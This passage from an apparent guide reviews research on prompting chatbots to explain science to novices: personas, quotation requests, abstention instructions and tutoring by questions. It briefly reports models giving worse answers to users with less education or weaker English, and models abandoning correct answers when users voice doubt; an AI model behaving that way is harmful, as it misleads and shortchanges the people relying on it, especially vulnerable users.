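Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared prompts beginning "You are a" and "You are talking to a", each followed by the same role. They tested 162 roles on nine open models with 2,410 multiple-choice questions. "You are talking to a" gave significantly better accuracy, although the difference was small. No persona did significantly better than a prompt without one.

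Naming the reader in the prompt also changes how simply a model writes, as one would expect. In *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), a system that explained the output of predictive software wrote more simply for patients than for clinicians or data scientists.

However, describing oneself in the prompt may make the answers worse. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model it tested performed somewhat worse for users with less education or weaker English. Those models are old, and the finding may not hold today. It is still a reason to tell the model what one knows about the subject ("I know what static electricity is") rather than one's general schooling, which is also less useful for choosing where an explanation should start.

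#### What an expert persona changes

Telling a model to answer as a physicist may make its explanation sound more like a physicist's. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, conclude that personas improve style and safety but make models worse at recalling facts. In their main example, a short expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%.

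In one case, Mistral-7B correctly worked out that the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice is 35/36. When prompted to answer as a mathematics expert, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3. There is only one, a double 1.

Long expert personas raised scores on open-ended science and engineering tasks by 0.60 points out of 10, as marked by another model, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. The researchers attribute the science gain to structure that suited the marker, not to additional facts. A novice could also easily mistake better structure for better science.

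Hu and colleagues tested only small models, and some of their results don't fit the conclusion well. With expert personas, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Worse recall alone shouldn't push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, so the persona may have stopped the model from answering in a form the marking software could read. Style didn't always improve either. Mistral-7B's average on the open-ended tasks fell from 8.74 to 7.16, and its writing score fell too.

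The researchers' remedy, PRISM, trains a model to behave as if it had an expert persona only on requests where that helps. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the overall score from 71.8 to 73.5. MMLU accuracy did not change, mainly because the trained behaviour stayed off for about 94% of the questions.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, came closer to what a novice does. They had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers out of 5:

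| Average mark | No persona | General expert | Persona chosen to fit the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |

Expert personas made answers deeper but less clear. On questions asking for advice, the persona chosen to fit the question had the best overall average. The plain prompt did best on questions asking for an explanation, and on science questions. No people rated the answers, but the pattern is plausible because an expert's extra terminology can make an explanation harder for a novice to follow.

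Newer models show a similar trade-off. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took requests in which real users had assigned the model a role, and ran each with and without the role on eight models. With the role, six models, including GPT-5.4, gave deeper answers, while the depth of answers from Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. All eight became worse at following explicit instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences, with compliance falling by 17 to 30 points. Asking a model to answer as a physicist may therefore make it less likely to keep to a 150-word limit.

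The paper also reports that personas led to more unsupported details, such as statistics without a source, but this evidence is weaker. The change was under 2.5 points in every model, GPT-5.4 improved slightly, and the effect disappeared after the researchers adjusted for answer length.

### Documents and quotations

Supplying a document can help in a way that a persona can't, because it gives the model more information. A pasted article should reduce errors about the facts it contains, much as web search did in Fan and colleagues' test, and the user knows which source the model was given. *Prompting*, a guide from the London School of Economics, recommends pasting in the text and asking for direct quotations, which the user can find with a word search.

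Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested such a prompt on 14 models. They wrote 222 questions based on medical guidelines, supplied the relevant sections, and told the models to follow each claim with an exact quotation. Software checked the quotations against the guidelines, and a language model judged whether each quotation supported every part of its claim. The researchers then searched the same sections for better quotations to see whether the guidelines supported the remaining claims:

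| Share of claims | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports it | Full support after searching again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Models can evidently copy accurately when told to, apart from some small ones. Almost a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not match the source. Claude Opus 5's main problem was quoting too little. For example, it might claim that the candy's wintergreen flavouring turns ultraviolet light into blue light but quote only "emits blue light". The reader couldn't confirm the part about ultraviolet light from that quotation, though the next line of the article might confirm it. Asking for the complete passage might fix this, but the researchers didn't try it.

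The study also had no comparison without the request for quotations, so it doesn't show that quoting made the claims more accurate. It shows that most large models will give a reader quotations to check. A novice can easily check that a quotation is in the article. Judging whether it supports the claim is harder, but still easier than reading the whole article.

### "Say so if you don't know" and "check your answer"

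The effect of allowing a model to decline is hard to control. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic problems cut accuracy by an average of 19.8 points, because models chose it for many problems they had previously solved. Replacing "Unknown" with unrelated words had a similar effect, so many of those responses can't have reflected real doubt. On multiple-choice questions about science and medicine, the same change made little difference.

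Other instructions have had little effect on some models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) had models state their confidence in an answer and lose points if the answer was wrong. Telling them to use that confidence to decide whether to answer changed almost nothing. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that told models to decline below a certain confidence worked on GPT-4o but hardly affected Gemma 3 27B until the threshold was very high. Another model wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 worked well on Gemma. Ordinary users wouldn't know to try a paraphrase, because they can't see how often the model should have declined.

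Comparing two independent answers works better. Kalai and colleagues greatly reduced GPT-5's wrong answers this way, though they also lost some right ones. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) found that such methods reduce errors mainly by withholding answers, including many right ones. Its own method lost fewer right answers but requires training the model, which a user can't do.

A user can approximate the comparison by asking the same question in two separate conversations and distrusting any specific fact that differs. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is riskier, since models sometimes abandon correct answers when the user doubts them. In *How I use LLMs to learn new subjects*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025) also advises starting a new conversation after a suspected hallucination, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Two matching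 answers can still both be wrong, particularly if the false explanation is common.

### Asking the model to teach by questions

A user can also tell the model to ask them questions, so that their answers reveal what they have misunderstood. The closest test is Eleftheriou and colleagues' coin puzzle, on which people did better with a chatbot that gave hints than with a standard one. The researchers had set up the hint-giving chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a novice types "teach me by asking questions" into an ordinary one.

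When Goedecke tried this method on the basics of a field, he soon reached questions he couldn't answer, and the model kept asking leading questions when he wanted it to supply the information. He recommends it only for subjects one already knows well. This is one person's account, but it helps explain the puzzle result. The puzzle contains everything needed to find the coin, but a novice can't deduce from questions alone that nitrogen gives off ultraviolet light. For an unfamiliar science, it is probably better to ask for the explanation first and for questions about it afterwards, although nobody seems to have tested that order.

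Novices can use a ready-made prompt of this kind. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* page includes papers with tutoring prompts for students, but the page has no results on how much students learn from them.

### Is a poor answer the user's fault?

When someone complains about a bad answer, others often reply that the prompt was bad. This assumes that a better prompt would have fixed the answer and that the user could have written it.

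Blaming the prompt is fairly reasonable when the user left out something they knew. LSE's guide quotes the sociologist Mark Carrigan, who noticed in 2023 that critics' examples of superficial answers came from very short prompts with no context. The guide suggests writing as if to a new colleague on their first day. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* compares prompting to spreadsheet modelling in the early days of personal computers, when the value of the machine depended on who was using it. Most of the changes that help are ordinary ones that anybody can make, such as describing what they saw, attaching the article they are asking about, or mentioning that they stopped studying physics at sixteen.

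Better prompts usually exist, but they are easy to identify only afterwards. The Wharton results imply that a model would do better on many of the questions it gets wrong if the prompt were worded differently. Zheng and colleagues found that picking the best of their personas for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, though some gain is inevitable with 162 attempts at every question. When they tried to predict the best persona in advance, they often did no better than picking at random. It would therefore be unfair to blame a user for not choosing "please" over "I order you".

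Adding missing information to a prompt helps more predictably, but it doesn't fix every fault. The models Bean and colleagues tested often chose the wrong course of action even when given the full medical scenarios. An instruction can't supply a fact the model never learned. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and they still often failed. In the 2025 study of medical abstracts, asking for accuracy made most models' summaries broader.

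The weakest assumption is that a novice could write the better prompt. General advice to "give more context" wouldn't have told Bean and colleagues' participant that the sudden onset of the headache mattered. *Thoughts on Learning from LLMs*, an essay by a mathematician, describes a related problem with learning whole subjects. The author finds chatbots excellent at answering specific questions, but a request to explain graph neural networks produced a badly ordered list of topics, with the foundations buried or missing. A learner, almost by definition, doesn't know the field well enough to reorder the list.

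The essay's author expects models to get better at this, and newer ones may have done so already. Still, if one sentence improved nearly everybody's answers, the company could add it to every conversation, so it would also be odd to blame users for leaving it out. A company could add Hua and colleagues' instruction to ask questions first, for example. Only users can supply what they saw and what they already know. It seems fair to expect that much of a novice, but not the technical term, the decisive detail or the wording that suits the latest model.

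### One prompt, before and after

Someone who has read the popular advice might write:

> You are a world-class physicist. Think step by step and be 100% accurate. Why does candy glow? Include recent references.

The evidence favours something more like this:

> I crushed a wintergreen candy with pliers in a dark room and saw a blue flash when it broke. What made the light? If I've assumed something false, correct that first. I know that static electricity makes sparks, but I've never studied chemistry, so explain any technical term when you first use it. I've attached a review article. After each main claim, copy the complete passage that supports it, and tell me if the article doesn't cover something.

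| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Describe what happened | Good. Models do consistently better on fully specified questions. |
| Attach a review article | Fairly good for facts, though a summary can still overstate them. |
| Explain technical terms | Fairly good. Raters found explained definitions easier than simplified ones. |
| Copy the supporting passage | Fairly good that large models comply. Asking for the complete passage is untested. |
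| State what the reader knows | Some. Models adjust their vocabulary, but may not supply the missing concepts. |
| Correct false assumptions, admit gaps | Weak. The first is untested in this form, and instructions to decline have mixed effects. |
| Drop the physicist | Good that it costs no accuracy, and some evidence that it makes explanations clearer. |
| Drop "step by step" | Good for models that already reason before answering. |
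| Drop "be 100% accurate" | Weak. One similar instruction backfired, on older models. |
| Drop the request for recent references | Good for a chatbot without search, which recalls recent papers worst. |

Nobody has tested the second prompt as a whole. It also requires a review article, which may be hard to find if the reader doesn't know what the effect is called. They could first ask a chatbot with search for the name, triboluminescence, and then look for a review in a library database.
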